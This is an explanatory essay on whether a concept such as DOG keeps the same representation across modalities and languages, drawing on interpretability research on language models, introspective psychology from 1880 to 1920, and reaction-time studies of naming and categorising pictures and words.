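# Does a meaning keep the same representation across pictures, speech, writing and languages? Evidence from psychology and machine learning

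## What it means for a meaning to stay the same

A person can meet the concept DOG in a photograph, in the spoken or written word "dog", or in the French word "chien". The capitals distinguish the concept from any word for it, a notation also used in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), a study of translation inside language models. Each of these forms produces a pattern of activity in the brain, and an artificial neural network that processes pictures or text turns its input into a list of numbers. Psychologists and computer scientists call such a pattern or list a representation, and both have asked how much of it stays the same when only the form of a meaning changes. William James held in 1890 that the form makes little difference to the thought. Machine learning researchers took up the question recently, and they have the advantage of being able to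 read out every number a model computes.

The form that carries a meaning is its vehicle. Vehicles can differ in several ways at once, and a representation might survive one difference but not another, so experimenters try to change one thing at a time. Going from a photograph of a dog to the spoken word "dog" changes the modality, the channel through which the meaning arrives. (Researchers usually count text as a separate modality, although readers take it in through their eyes.) Going from "dog" to "chien" changes the language but keeps the modality. Changing the script can leave both the language and the words the same. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) isolates this change using Serbian, which its speakers write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The two scripts map onto each other almost perfectly, character by character, so a sentence can be converted from one to the other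 without changing its meaning. Paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the language and script.

### Invariance and its weaker relatives

The technical term for staying the same is invariance. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) gives the usual definition, in which a system f is invariant to a change t if applying t to the input x does not change the output, so f(t(x)) = f(x). If t replaces a picture of a dog with the word "dog", an invariant system gives the same output for both. Equivariance is more general. The output can change, but only by a fixed rule t′, so f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)). For example, turning an image by 90 degrees might shift the pattern of activity sideways by a set amount.

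Invariance alone is not enough, because a system that responds to every input in the same way is perfectly invariant but represents nothing. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports that networks with random weights can be more invariant than trained ones, and that apparent invariance to unfamiliar images may be mere insensitivity. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) pairs invariance with discriminability. For DOG, this means that the picture and the word must produce the same response, and that this response must differ from the one to CAT.

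What has to be the same is still open, and the candidates differ in strength.

In the strongest sense, a meaning stays the same when its whole representation is identical across pictures, speech, writing and languages. An observer could not then tell from a person's neural activity whether the person had seen a dog or heard the word. This cannot be true of the eye and the ear, so anyone who defends the claim has to specify a later stage of processing at which it holds.

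A weaker requirement is that some neurons, or some features of a model, respond to DOG whether it is presented in a picture, in speech or in writing, and in every language. Other units may respond only to the picture or only to the sound.

An even weaker requirement is that the representations share a component, with one part staying constant and another marking the vehicle. For languages, Dumas and colleagues write this as a sum, z = z_C + z_ℓ, where z_C depends only on the concept C and z_ℓ only on the language ℓ. The two terms lie in perpendicular parts of the space, so either can change without affecting the other. An individual neuron may carry some of both terms, so it need not respond the same way in different languages.

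The weakest of the four is shared geometry. Only the distances among meanings are alike in two forms, such as pictures and speech, and different units may carry the meanings in each. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015) illustrate this in *Multivariate cross-classification* with human and monkey brains. In both, the response to bananas is closer to the response to carrots than to the response to faces. But the pattern for a banana in one brain may look nothing like the pattern in the other, and differences in anatomy make it hard even to line the two up.

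All four compete with the view that each vehicle has its own code and a separate mechanism translates between them. Dumas and colleagues spell out what this would involve for a language model. If concept and language are entangled, the model needs one mechanism for each pair of input and output languages, which makes ninety for ten languages. If they are separate, it needs one for each output language, to turn a concept into a word, which makes ten. Both designs could translate "dog" correctly, so a correct translation does not show which one a model uses.

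A brain region that responds to both pictures and words may contain two intermingled populations of neurons, one for each. Researchers usually test for this with cross-decoding. They train a classifier, a program that sorts patterns into categories, on responses to one and test it on responses to the other. Kaplan and colleagues review two studies that applied this test to actions. In 2008, Dinstein and colleagues scanned people who performed or watched the three gestures of rock, paper, scissors. In a region called the anterior intraparietal sulcus, classifiers could tell apart the performed gestures and also the watched ones, but a classifier trained on one kind failed on the other, which suggested two separate codes. Earlier studies had typically grouped measurement points in spheres. In 2010, Oosterhof and colleagues grouped them along the folded surface of the cortex, and classifiers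 trained on one kind of action then worked on the other in the same region. A failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence of separate codes until other ways of selecting the data have failed too.

### A worked example with two animals

Two concepts, each represented by three numbers, are enough to show how these claims differ. The first two numbers stand for the concept, with DOG at (2, 0) and CAT at (0, 2), and the third stands for the language, 1 for English and 5 for French.

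| Word | Original code | Code with a swap in French |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| cat | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| chien | (2, 0, 5) | (0, 2, 5) |
| chat | (0, 2, 5) | (2, 0, 5) |

In the original code, "dog" and "chien" have the same first two coordinates, (2, 0), and differ only in the third, which puts them 4 apart. "Dog" is closer to "cat", at a distance of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83. A researcher who looked only for the nearest neighbour of "dog" in the whole vocabulary would find "cat", and might conclude that the system sorts words first by language and then by meaning, overlooking the part of the representation that is exactly the same for "dog" and "chien".

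Other sensible measures give different answers for the same four vectors. If the search covers only French words, the nearest one to "dog" is "chien", at a distance of 4, compared with 4.90 for "chat". Cosine similarity, a common choice in machine learning, compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. By this measure, "dog" is more similar to its translation "chien" (0.75) than to "cat" (0.20), but "chien" is more similar to "chat" (0.86) than to "dog" (0.75).

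The last column swaps the first two coordinates in French only. The distance between "chien" and "chat" is still 2.83. A swap of this kind is a reflection, so it would preserve every distance in a French vocabulary of any size, and the two languages still fully share their geometry. But a classifier that has learned from English that a large first coordinate means DOG will label "chien" as CAT and "chat" as DOG. The code is still equivariant, because one rule (swap the first two coordinates and add 4 to the third) turns each English vector into its French counterpart, and anyone who knew the rule could undo it.

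Whether two representations count as the same therefore depends on the measure. Each measure ignores some transformations and detects others, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) lists which ones. Linear regression finds the best linear map from one space to the other, so it ignores any invertible linear transformation. Procrustes analysis allows only rotations and reflections. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares only the rank order of the distances between points. None of the three would detect the swap. If French had instead multiplied the second coordinate by three, regression would still have reported a perfect match, but Procrustes analysis would not have.

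Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, explain why measures of geometry are still popular. The coordinates of two systems rarely correspond, so researchers compute a table of distances within each system and compare the tables. This removes the coordinates, along with any information about which units contributed to the distances. The tables are also not a neutral summary. According to *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026), two codes that carry equivalent information can score as different, and earlier work had shown that very dissimilar systems can score as alike.

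The choice of items also matters, perhaps more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech models with simple acoustic measurements across fifteen languages on how well they reproduced the known acoustic layout of the vowels. The models scored 0.0545 higher on a correlation scale. Comparing a different set of the same number of vowels changed that difference by 0.146 on average. Although this study tested vowels rather than concepts, the choice of items could well make a study of DOG, CAT and TEAPOT differ from a study of three breeds of dog.

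The toy example is also easier than real cases because we know which coordinate to drop. In a brain or a trained network, researchers must find the shared part from data, which is possible only under conditions that theorists have worked out formally.

### What the instruments record

Most evidence from human brains comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany the activity of neurons. The scanner records one signal per voxel, described in *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* as a box of tissue with sides in the range of millimetres. The signal mainly reflects the input that groups of neurons receive and only indirectly their own firing. *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain*, a study of birdsong, therefore notes that fMRI detects a preference only if many neurons in one place share it, and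 that it cannot show what single neurons prefer. If a voxel responds to both the picture of a dog and the word, it may contain neurons that respond to both, or some that respond to the picture and others that respond to the word.

Electrodes can settle that for the cells they reach, but surgeons have few reasons to place them in a human brain. *Relation between functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and single neuron* (Ojemann, Ramsey and Ojemann, 2013) notes that the recordings usually come from patients whose epilepsy resists medication. Single-neuron recording therefore gives fine detail at a few sites, usually in people with a neurological illness, while imaging can cover the whole brain in healthy people but in less detail.

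Researchers can inspect every unit in a language model. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. As Dumas and colleagues describe it, each layer adds an update to the vector at every position, using that position and the ones before it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one piece of input. "The representation of DOG" in a model is therefore an activation at a layer and position that the researcher chooses. Karne, for example, read the activation at the final token of each sentence.

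Single numbers in an activation are often hard to interpret, so many researchers look instead for features, which are directions in activation space that each respond to one recognisable property. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. In this view, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In the toy example, a French sentence about a dog would combine the DOG direction with the direction for French. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, a condition called superposition. The directions then have to overlap, and individual neurons may respond to several unrelated things, so a search for a DOG neuron can fail even when the network has a DOG feature.

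A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Karne's dictionaries had 65,536 features each. Researchers can compare two inputs by their overlap score, which is the number of features active for both divided by the number active for either. If "dog" activates features A, B, C and D and "chien" activates A, B, C and E, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

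These dictionaries are estimates, however. Shi and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several entries, which could make two vehicles look more different than they are. They also note that a feature may be easy to describe in words yet have no effect on what the network does. To show that a feature has an effect, a researcher has to alter it and observe a change in the output.

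*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the common design for models that accept pictures. A vision encoder divides the image into patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels and computes a vector for each, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 vectors. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small network called a projection then converts each patch vector to the size of a word vector, and the resulting visual tokens go in front of the text tokens. In their own experiments, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues trained only the projection and froze the language model, which had learned from text alone. Sharing a space in this sense guarantees only that the visual tokens have the same number of coordinates as word vectors. They could still occupy a region that contains no word vectors. A different family of models has separate encoders for images and text, trained so that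 a picture and its caption receive similar vectors.

### Controls

To compare representations across pictures, speech, writing and languages, researchers first need items whose meanings match. In *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations*, Dutch–French bilinguals named pictures, read words and listened to words for the same ten concepts on different days. Each concept had two pictures chosen to look as different as possible, so that a shared visual detail could not be mistaken for a shared meaning. Even simple nouns match only loosely across languages. Dumas and colleagues count both "Katze" and "Kater" as German words for CAT, and accept "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" for SHOP in French. A caption for a whole scene may fit more than one picture. To prevent this, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) chose the seventy test scenes in *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision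 and language from fMRI* by hand.

The comparison also needs a baseline from unrelated pairs, because even these rarely score zero for similarity. Karne found an average overlap score of 0.58 between the same Serbian sentence in its two scripts. Unrelated sentences in the two scripts scored 0.28, so nearly half of the raw score does not come from the sentence's meaning. Unrelated Serbian and English sentences scored 0.19, but using that as the baseline would attribute to meaning some overlap that comes only from both sentences being Serbian.

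*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) finds a baseline for any measure by shuffling the pairs, so that each picture is matched with the wrong caption, and recomputing the score. Some measures stay well above zero after shuffling, and their scores rise as the model gets wider relative to the number of items. A measure that counts shared neighbours is less affected. If each of n items has k nearest neighbours, two unrelated systems will share a fraction k/(n − 1) of them on average, or 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,001 items.

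A cross-decoding score needs to be compared with the score within each vehicle as well as with chance. Kaplan and colleagues treat the within-vehicle score as a soft ceiling. If a classifier can tell spoken "dog" from spoken "cat" only 60 per cent of the time, 58 per cent across vehicles is a good result. They add that a classifier may succeed by detecting something other than meaning. If dogs hold people's attention more than cats do in both pictures and speech, for example, the classifier may be detecting the difference in attention. Using more categories that differ in more respects makes this less likely.

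In studies of people, the hardest explanation to rule out is that participants convert one form into another themselves. Someone who sees a photograph of a dog may silently say "dog". Brain activity for the picture and for the word will then match because both involve the English word. Readers may likewise picture what they read. Some experimental designs can encourage this. In *Decoding semantics across fMRI sessions with different stimulus modalities*, participants silently listed the properties of each object, and they saw its picture in both the spoken-word and the written-word session. A classifier that transfers between the sessions could be relying on the picture or the silent list. Nikolaus and colleagues asked people to press a button when a caption described the picture just before it, or when a picture matched the caption just before it. They acknowledge that this may have encouraged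 inner speech and imagery.

Timing can partly test whether the shared signal comes from viewers naming the pictures, since they have to recognise a pictured dog before finding its name. *Spatiotemporal Properties of Common Semantic Categories for Words and Pictures* reports that the shared semantic signal begins at about 150 milliseconds for pictures and 230 for words, which leaves little time to name the picture first. But participants had a reason to name the pictures, because about every fifth trial included a memory question, and after a picture the question was presented as a word.

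Bilinguals can translate without noticing. *Electrophysiological correlates of masked orthographic and phonological priming in Chinese–English bilinguals* describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which Chinese–English bilinguals decided whether strings of letters were English words. Just before each target, the screen showed another English word, masked so that participants were not aware of it. "East" and "thing" have nothing obvious in common in English, but their Chinese translations, *dong* and *dongxi*, begin with the same character. Participants responded faster to such pairs than to unrelated ones, although they did not realise that the translations overlapped. Telling them not to translate would not have prevented them from doing so. *Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task* examines whether this happens in every task by giving Spanish–Catalan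 bilinguals the same words in two different tasks.

Language models raise a similar problem. Dumas and colleagues cite work by Wendler and colleagues, who decoded a model's middle layers into words and found English before the model answered in another language. If such a model represents French and Chinese words in the same way, that could mean that it has a concept belonging to no language, or that it processes both languages through English.

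## What people reported about their own thinking, 1880 to 1920

Between 1880 and 1920, psychologists studying what thought consists of often asked people to describe their own thinking, a method they called introspection. William James used such descriptions in "The Stream of Thought", a chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), to argue that the form a thought takes matters little. His argument is about whole trains of thought rather than single concepts such as DOG.

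### James's argument

James holds that the meaning of a train of thought is its conclusion. He points out that people remember the upshot of a book even when they cannot recall a single sentence, and that a speaker can seldom repeat a remark word for word but can easily rephrase it. If the conclusion is what lasts, the steps towards it can vary without changing the meaning.

James imagines several thinkers who start from the same experience and reach the same practical conclusion. One thinks in English words and another in German. One relies mostly on visual images and another on tactile ones. Some reach the conclusion quickly, and others hesitate and take many steps. James holds that all of them have had "substantially the same thought", although each would be astonished to see what went through the others' minds.

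James himself raises a difficulty with this. As people think, they feel each word or image as bringing them closer to the conclusion or leading them away from it. He asks whether a series of words and a series of images can really produce the same pattern of feeling, since words can be related in ways that pictures can't, such as by rhyming.

James's answer depends on what he calls the fringe, a dim awareness of relations that surrounds every word and image. He compares it to the overtones that make the same note sound different on different instruments. Considered only as sounds, words have relations that images lack. But people use words as signs, and through long use the words have acquired relations to one another, and to the conclusion, that parallel those among images. James takes the mechanism from the rhetorician George Campbell. If thunder and lightning regularly occur together,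 the ideas of thunder and lightning become associated. Each idea is also associated with its word, so the two words become associated as well.

This is closest to shared geometry, one of the kinds of sameness described earlier, in which the items differ but the relations among them correspond. James sometimes goes further, writing that the fringes themselves may be the same in very different systems of imagery. His own observations make that doubtful for languages. He notes that someone who knows English and French and begins a sentence in French will continue in French, feels that the French words belong together, and would be startled by an English one. James ends up with three fringes around each word in a sentence: the feelings that it belongs to a familiar vocabulary, that it fits the grammar, and that it leads towards a conclusion. The English and the German thinker could fully share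 only the third. His account therefore resembles the one Dumas and colleagues proposed for language models, in that both have one part for the concept and another for the language.

The feeling that words fit together is also an unreliable guide to meaning. James remembered a newspaper report in which birds' morning song made the air "moist, cool, and pleasant". He suspected the reporter had written it without thinking and that many readers had accepted it. If nonsense can feel right, two trains of thought that feel alike may differ in meaning.

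James argues that the same object can recur in thought, but that no mental state ever recurs exactly, even when a person hears the same piano note twice, because the brain has changed in the meantime. He compares thinking in words to algebra, where one can manipulate symbols for a long time without asking what they stand for, but must give the last one a value. A person thinking in words must likewise translate the concluding word or phrase into sensory images, or the thought remains "unrealized and pale". He does not propose that thought ends in a code belonging to no sense or language. He assumes that the English and the German thinker reach the same conclusion, Z, and counts their thoughts as the same for that reason, but he does not show that they represent Z in the same way.

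### People without mental pictures

James had two kinds of evidence that people can think in different materials. One was a survey of mental imagery that Francis Galton published in 1880. James reports that Galton asked people to call to mind their breakfast table as they had sat down to it that morning, then describe how bright the picture was, how sharply defined the objects were and whether the colours looked natural. To Galton's astonishment, most of the scientists he asked first said they knew nothing of mental imagery. Many other people, including schoolchildren, said they saw such pictures distinctly and in full colour.

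Galton concluded that scientists as a class have weak visual imagery, but he admitted that his respondents were not a random sample and that some people with little or no imagery had not replied. Some of the disagreement may also have been about words. One correspondent objected that he could call his recollection of a scene a "mental image" only as a figure of speech. He wrote that he did not see it any more than a man sees the thousand lines of Sophocles that he can recite. Galton thought such correspondents had a deficiency they had not noticed, much like colour blindness. But a person could have faint images and still object to the phrase.

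One of James's friends, whom he considered exceptionally intelligent, could form no image of his breakfast table. The friend said that he simply "knew" that it had seated four people and had a white cloth, a butter-dish, a coffee-pot and radishes on it. James supposed that this knowledge consisted entirely of words. He argued that if the words "coffee" and "eggs" lead a man to give his cook the same orders as images would, they are just as good a material for thought.

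Since 2015 researchers have used the term aphantasia for the inability to form visual images at will, and the friend's account fits that description. It does not support James's guess about words, because a man who says he simply knows that the cloth was white has reported neither an image nor a silent sentence. He may have kept the visual information in a form that he did not experience as either. Galton believed that people without mental pictures relied mainly on a sense of incipient movement, and he noted that some of them could describe scenes vividly or even become accomplished painters. If so, people can have visual knowledge without conscious pictures.

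The other evidence concerned thought without language. A teacher named Ballard, who had lost his hearing in infancy, recalled that he began to wonder how the world came into being at eight or nine, at least two years before he went to school and learned to write. Passing a large tree stump on a ride with his father, he asked himself whether the first man could have come out of it. He rejected the idea because the stump was left from a tree that must itself have grown from the ground. James took this as proof that thought is possible without language. But Ballard already communicated with his family by gestures, and he wrote down his memories as an adult, in English. His account is good evidence that he had these questions early, but it is much weaker evidence of the form his thoughts took.

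### Thought without any images

Perhaps a thought can also occur without either words or pictures. The British philosopher G. F. Stout wrote in 1896 that an "imageless thought is no absurdity", and pointed to the way people understand words without picturing anything. The American psychologist James Rowland Angell replied in *Thought and Imagery* (1897) that Stout had overlooked some images. A reader may have no image for each word but a vague one for the whole sentence. He added that the image is often itself a word, which is hard to notice while hearing or reading words. Angell found slight strains in the muscles of his chest, neck and face between images. He also knew someone whose concept of an equation consisted largely of muscular strains held in balance.

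Angell recounts in *Imageless Thought* (1911) that Stout then explained he had meant only that understanding what an image means is a further part of the experience, which nobody can reduce to the image. An image might still always be present. Angell doubted that any reputable psychologist would disagree. The dispute was over the stronger claim that some moments of thought contain no image or sensation. A defender of James needs only the weaker claim, because if the meaning is more than the image, it could stay the same while the image changes from a picture to a word.

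According to Titchener's *Lectures on the Experimental Psychology of the Thought-Processes* (1909), Alfred Binet had his two daughters, aged thirteen and fourteen and a half, write down twenty words in Paris. He asked them whether, for each word, they had thought of nothing, of something in general or of a particular thing. One of his observers said that the word "to-morrow" gave her a vague thought that she could translate into words and feelings but could hardly describe.

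The largest group of studies came from the University of Würzburg in Germany. Karl Marbe (1901) had trained observers make simple judgments, for example by adding two numbers or answering a factual question, and then report everything they had experienced. He wanted to find what turns an experience into a judgment, but his observers found nothing that did. They did report states such as doubt or certainty, which they could not break down into images or feelings. Marbe's colleagues called these conscious attitudes. Washburn's *Movement and Mental Imagery* (1916) describes an example from an experiment by Johannes Orth, in which the psychologist Oswald Külpe subtracted 217 from 1,000. Külpe saw the two numbers, one under the other, and the words "seven hundred" came to him, followed after a pause by "eighty-three". He could say only that a peculiar conscious attitude had filled the pause.

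Narziss Ach (1905) asked people to press a key when they saw certain colours or letters, and to describe the experience immediately afterwards. They often knew what a word meant, or that they still had something to do, without having a mental image of it. Ach suggested that a word partly arouses many associated ideas at once, which stay unconscious but together give the word a definite meaning. Under this theory, a person could understand "dog" without experiencing any of the sights and sounds that the word can call up, although their traces in the brain would still be active.

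Karl Bühler (1907) set harder tasks. He read out a question or an aphorism and timed how long the observer took to answer yes or no. The observer then described what had happened in between. When asked whether our thought can grasp the nature of thought, one observer, Külpe, answered yes after six seconds. He reported that the question had first struck him as comic, and he suspected a trick. Then he thought of Hegel's objection to Kant and knew exactly what it was about, without any words or images. The name "Hegel" came only afterwards, as a sound with a feeling of speaking it. Bühler concluded from such reports that thoughts are a separate kind of element in the mind, with no sensory quality of their own.

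In another of his experiments, published in 1908, people heard two lists of proverbs, one after the other. For each proverb in the second list, they had to recall one from the first with a similar meaning. For example, a saying about a farmer who mends the cow-house after someone has stolen the calf went with one about people who check the cask when the wine is already running into the cellar. The two sayings make the same point with different scenes and different main words, so this task comes closer to testing James's claim than the others do. But it doesn't show how people represented the shared point, because they might have matched the sayings by comparing mental pictures of the two late repairs.

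The American psychologist Robert Woodworth held the most extreme view, that an image and a meaning could each call up the other, and that either could occur alone. Others argued from translation. A writer in *The Psychological Review* (1915) found it curious that people can think the same thought in different words, and even in different languages, if words are really the parts of a thought. This argument counts against identifying a thought with one particular set of words, but not against the view that each version of the thought has its own images and only what the thinker can do with them is the same.

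### Meaning as context

Edward Titchener, a psychologist at Cornell University, proposed a context theory of meaning, in which a sensation or image gets its meaning from the other sensations and images that accompany it in a given situation. He believed the first contexts were bodily. An animal facing danger tenses, and the feeling of tensing is what the danger means to it. In people, words took over much of this role. The printed word "dog" might then get its meaning from a mental picture in one reader, the inner sound of the word in another, and a slight impulse to draw back in a third.

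Titchener had exceptionally rich imagery and described it in detail. In his mind, an image of the tide coming in over a rocky beach stood for the progress of science, though the same image could also recall an afternoon's walk. James had written that people have a feeling of "but" just as they have a feeling of blue. Titchener's feeling of "but" included an image of the bald head and black shoulder of an emphatic lecturer who had often used the word. Titchener also felt himself acting the word out in his muscles.

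Titchener allowed that any mental process might serve as the meaning of any other. Two people might then understand "dog" equally well but experience nothing in common, and one person's experience of a picture of a dog might have nothing in common with their experience of the word. James had expected the feelings of relation to stay alike when the images changed, but Titchener analysed those feelings into further images and strains, which vary from person to person.

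He also allowed that a familiar meaning may not appear in consciousness at all. He had sometimes recognised a shade of grey without noticing any image, word or bodily feeling, and he thought the same might happen when someone at dinner turns from a neighbour who speaks one language to a neighbour who speaks another. In such cases the state of the brain would carry the meaning. This made the theory very hard to refute by introspection, because any image observers found counted as the context, and if they found none, the context was said to have faded with practice.

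### Attempts to time meaning and image

If an image gives a word its meaning, people should not grasp the meaning before they have the image, and this prediction did seem testable. Moore (1915), in *The temporal relations of meaning and imagery*, measured how quickly people reacted to the meaning and to the image. According to *Meaning and Process as Distinguished by the Reaction Method* (Weld, 1917), Moore showed people familiar words such as "key" and "fork" and asked them to react in some trials when they understood the word and in others when they had a visual image of the object. A second experiment compared reaction times for the purpose of an object and for an image of using it. A third used drawings instead of words and compared reaction times for the drawing's meaning and for its name. People almost always reacted faster to the meaning, and Moore decided against the context theory.

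Weld, also at Cornell, objected that familiar words were the wrong test, since their contexts might already have faded. He chose twenty-nine rare words his observers did not know, such as "peruke" and "hippogriff", and taught them the meanings from pen-and-ink drawings. In each trial he told the observer to react either to the meaning or to a visual image, and measured the time with a lip key and an electric chronoscope. His first two observers, both graduate students, gave opposite results. Dimmick took 1,381 milliseconds on average to react to an image and 1,482 to react to a meaning. Rich took 670 for an image and 583 for a meaning. Each average comes from more than 150 trials.

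The two men's descriptions explain the difference. Both men had the same instructions, but they timed different events. Dimmick accepted an image only if it showed the right object, and did not count a meaning as present until he had connected the word with the image. Rich reacted to any image as soon as it appeared, and to the first thing he knew about the word. With "peruke", for example, he thought of the word "wig" before the picture came to him.

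Weld looked at four series of trials in which observers had reacted faster to meaning. They had reported visual imagery with 48 of the 57 meanings, so a faster reaction to meaning did not show that images were absent.

With a third observer, W. S. Foster, Weld separated several things that "meaning" might refer to and listed the feeling or image that Foster said went with each. The times below come from one series, with nine or ten trials for each average.

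| What Foster reacted to as meaning | Time (ms) | Accompanying experience | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word is familiar | 540 | A "glow" | 559 |
| He could work out the meaning | 602 | Relaxation, mainly around the eyes | 684 |
| He has grasped the meaning | 726 | A visual image or a feeling of movement | 617 |

Meaning comes first in the first two rows, though the gap in the first row is too small to count for much. In the third row, it comes more than a tenth of a second later. Timing only the sense of being able to get the meaning would therefore support Moore, while timing the full meaning would support Titchener. Moore had not distinguished between the two. His instructions asked people to react when they understood the word, but he described them as reacting to the awareness that it had a meaning. Moore quoted fifteen reports of meaning, and Weld found that only four fitted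 this description.

Weld reasonably concluded that Moore had not refuted the context theory, but Weld's own results do little to support it. He had taught the words through pictures and told his observers to avoid learning them through other words, so visual images were bound to be prominent at first. Even then, Rich relied increasingly on words and felt movements. Weld also conceded that people might react faster to meanings than to images because they have more practice at it. In that case, even a consistent difference in reaction time would not show whether the meaning or the image had come first.

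### Why introspection could not decide

Angell complained in 1911 that the debate over imageless thought had come down to "It is!" and "It isn't!". He thought that either there were two kinds of mind, one of which could think without images, or some skilled observers were describing their experience wrongly. He preferred to think the observers were wrong, and compared finding two kinds of mind to discovering a race with six fingers on each hand. But he admitted that a suspiciously large number of people now reported imageless thought.

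Nobody could check who was right, because nobody had access to a thought apart from the thinker's description of it, which came afterwards and in words, whatever form the thought had taken. When Bühler's observers found no image, the psychologist G. E. Müller could reply that there had been an indistinct one. Bühler answered that thoughts are perfectly clear, and Washburn remarked that the two men must have meant different things by "distinct". Titchener suspected that Bühler's observers had described what they were thinking about instead of the experience of thinking.

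The evidence was also less independent than the number of studies suggests. Külpe served as an observer for Marbe, Orth, Bühler and Moore. Bühler had seven observers but relied on reports from only two, Külpe and Ernst Dürr. On the other side, the most detailed accounts of thinking in images came from Titchener, whose theory they supported.

Even better observers could have reported only what they were conscious of, and both Ach and Titchener believed that much of the processing of meaning is unconscious. Two people who reported different imagery might still represent DOG in the same way at some stage they could not observe, and two who both reported an imageless thought might represent it differently. Later psychologists avoided this problem by giving people tasks with right and wrong answers, so they could compare speed and accuracy across pictures, words and languages without asking anyone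 to describe a thought.

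## Experiments on speed and memory with pictures, words and two languages

Most of the experiments that replaced introspection compare theories by measuring how long people take to respond and what mistakes they make. A theory of how people understand a picture or a word implies a series of steps between seeing it and responding. If two theories imply different steps, they predict different delays or different mistakes.

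### Naming a picture and knowing what it shows

People take longer to name a drawing of a chair than to read the word "chair" aloud. James McKeen Cattell reported this in 1886, and *"When" Does Picture Naming Take Longer Than Word Reading?* (2016) notes that the difference can remain after intensive training. One explanation was that pictures and words have separate codes, and that converting one into the other takes time. In one version, only the verbal code gives access to facts such as a chair being furniture. A person looking at a drawing would then have to find the word before knowing what kind of thing it showed.

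In 1975, Mary Potter and Barbara Faulconer compared how quickly people name and categorize drawings and written words. Soliman (2015) describes the procedure in *Can the "Strength of Connections" Account Explain Picture and Word Naming*. Participants saw 96 items, half as line drawings and half as written words. In some blocks, they said the name aloud. In others, the researcher first gave a category, such as furniture, and participants said whether the object belonged to it. They took much longer to name drawings than words, but slightly less time to categorize drawings than words.

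Potter, Kroll and colleagues (1986), in *Pictures in Sentences*, repeated both tasks with new groups of sixteen people and found the same pattern.

| Task | Drawing (ms) | Written word (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Say the name | 752 | 534 |
| Decide whether it belongs to a category | 650 | 657 |

People seem to understand a drawing without first naming it silently. The name becomes available 218 milliseconds later for a drawing than for a word. If people needed the name first, and the remaining steps were the same, they should also take about 218 milliseconds longer to decide the category of a drawing. They were 7 milliseconds faster, a difference too small to be reliable. *Theoretical Analysis of the Cognitive Processing of Lexical and Pictorial Stimuli* proposes that naming a drawing is slower because people have to find a word for what they have recognised, whereas readers can turn letters into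 sounds directly.

Drawings were about as easy to see as words, so a difference in visibility is unlikely to have hidden a delay. *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection* reports that Potter and Faulconer found people needed 44 milliseconds of exposure to identify half of the drawings correctly and 46 to identify half of the words. Naming may be slow because a picture can have several suitable names, but that would also delay any decision that depended on the name, so it does not make it more plausible that people understand pictures by naming them.

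A more serious objection is that the time people take to say a word may not show when they first retrieve it, because they might retrieve some part of the word early and its pronunciation late. Potter and colleagues admit that they treat a word's entry in memory as a single unit, which is probably too simple. They cite an experiment by Schönle, Schön and Friedhoff, who showed German speakers a picture or a word together with *der*, *die* or *das* and asked whether the article was correct. Grammatical gender belongs to the German word and often has nothing to do with the object. Correct "yes" answers took 360 milliseconds longer for pictures than for words, although nobody had to pronounce the noun. At least one part of a word's entry besides its pronunciation is therefore also slower to retrieve from a picture.

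Soliman replicated the main pattern in 2015, using spoken answers for both tasks. In the first of two experiments, 25 students took 846 milliseconds to name pictures and 702 to categorise them as animate or inanimate. The order reversed for words, which took 546 milliseconds to read aloud and 853 to categorise. Soliman proposed that connections strengthen with use, so reading words aloud and getting meaning from pictures become fast because people do both often. This theory explains the reversal in more detail than Potter and Faulconer's does, but it also gives pictures their own route to meaning. One of its new predictions, about how much switching between tasks slows people down, held for words but failed for pictures. The experiment may also exaggerate how much faster people categorise pictures than words, because the students categorised words in the same block in which they named pictures,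 and that combination was harder overall.

All these tasks require fairly coarse knowledge. A viewer might see from the outline that a drawing shows an animal without yet knowing which one. Testing whether pictures give equally quick access to a more exact meaning requires a task that depends on that meaning.

### Sentences with a picture in them

Understanding a sentence is such a task. Potter, Valian and Faulconer (1977), in *Representation of a sentence and its pragmatic implications*, played people 96 spoken sentences, each followed by a word or a drawing, and asked whether the word or drawing was related to the sentence's meaning. Overall, response times for words and drawings did not differ significantly. In the 1986 experiments, Potter, Kroll and their co-authors replaced a word in a written sentence with a drawing. For example, participants read that Judy needed the stool to reach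 the lightbulb, with a drawing in place of the word "stool". In the implausible version, she was trying to reach the moon.

The words appeared one at a time in the same place, at twelve per second, more than twice the speed at which college students typically read. A reader who had to name the pictured stool would still be searching for its name after the next two words had passed. Forty people took part in the first experiment, and most of them judged whether the sentences were plausible. A picture slowed this judgment by 103 milliseconds but did not make it less accurate. In immediate recall, people left out 14 per cent of the words from sentences with a picture and 13 per cent from sentences without one.

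The delay of 103 milliseconds is about half the time naming would add, so these results alone do not fully rule out the naming theory. Surprise at seeing a picture among words could also have caused the delay. To make the matching word equally surprising, the researchers doubled its size. Sentences with pictures were still 118 milliseconds slower, but with sixteen people that difference was not reliable.

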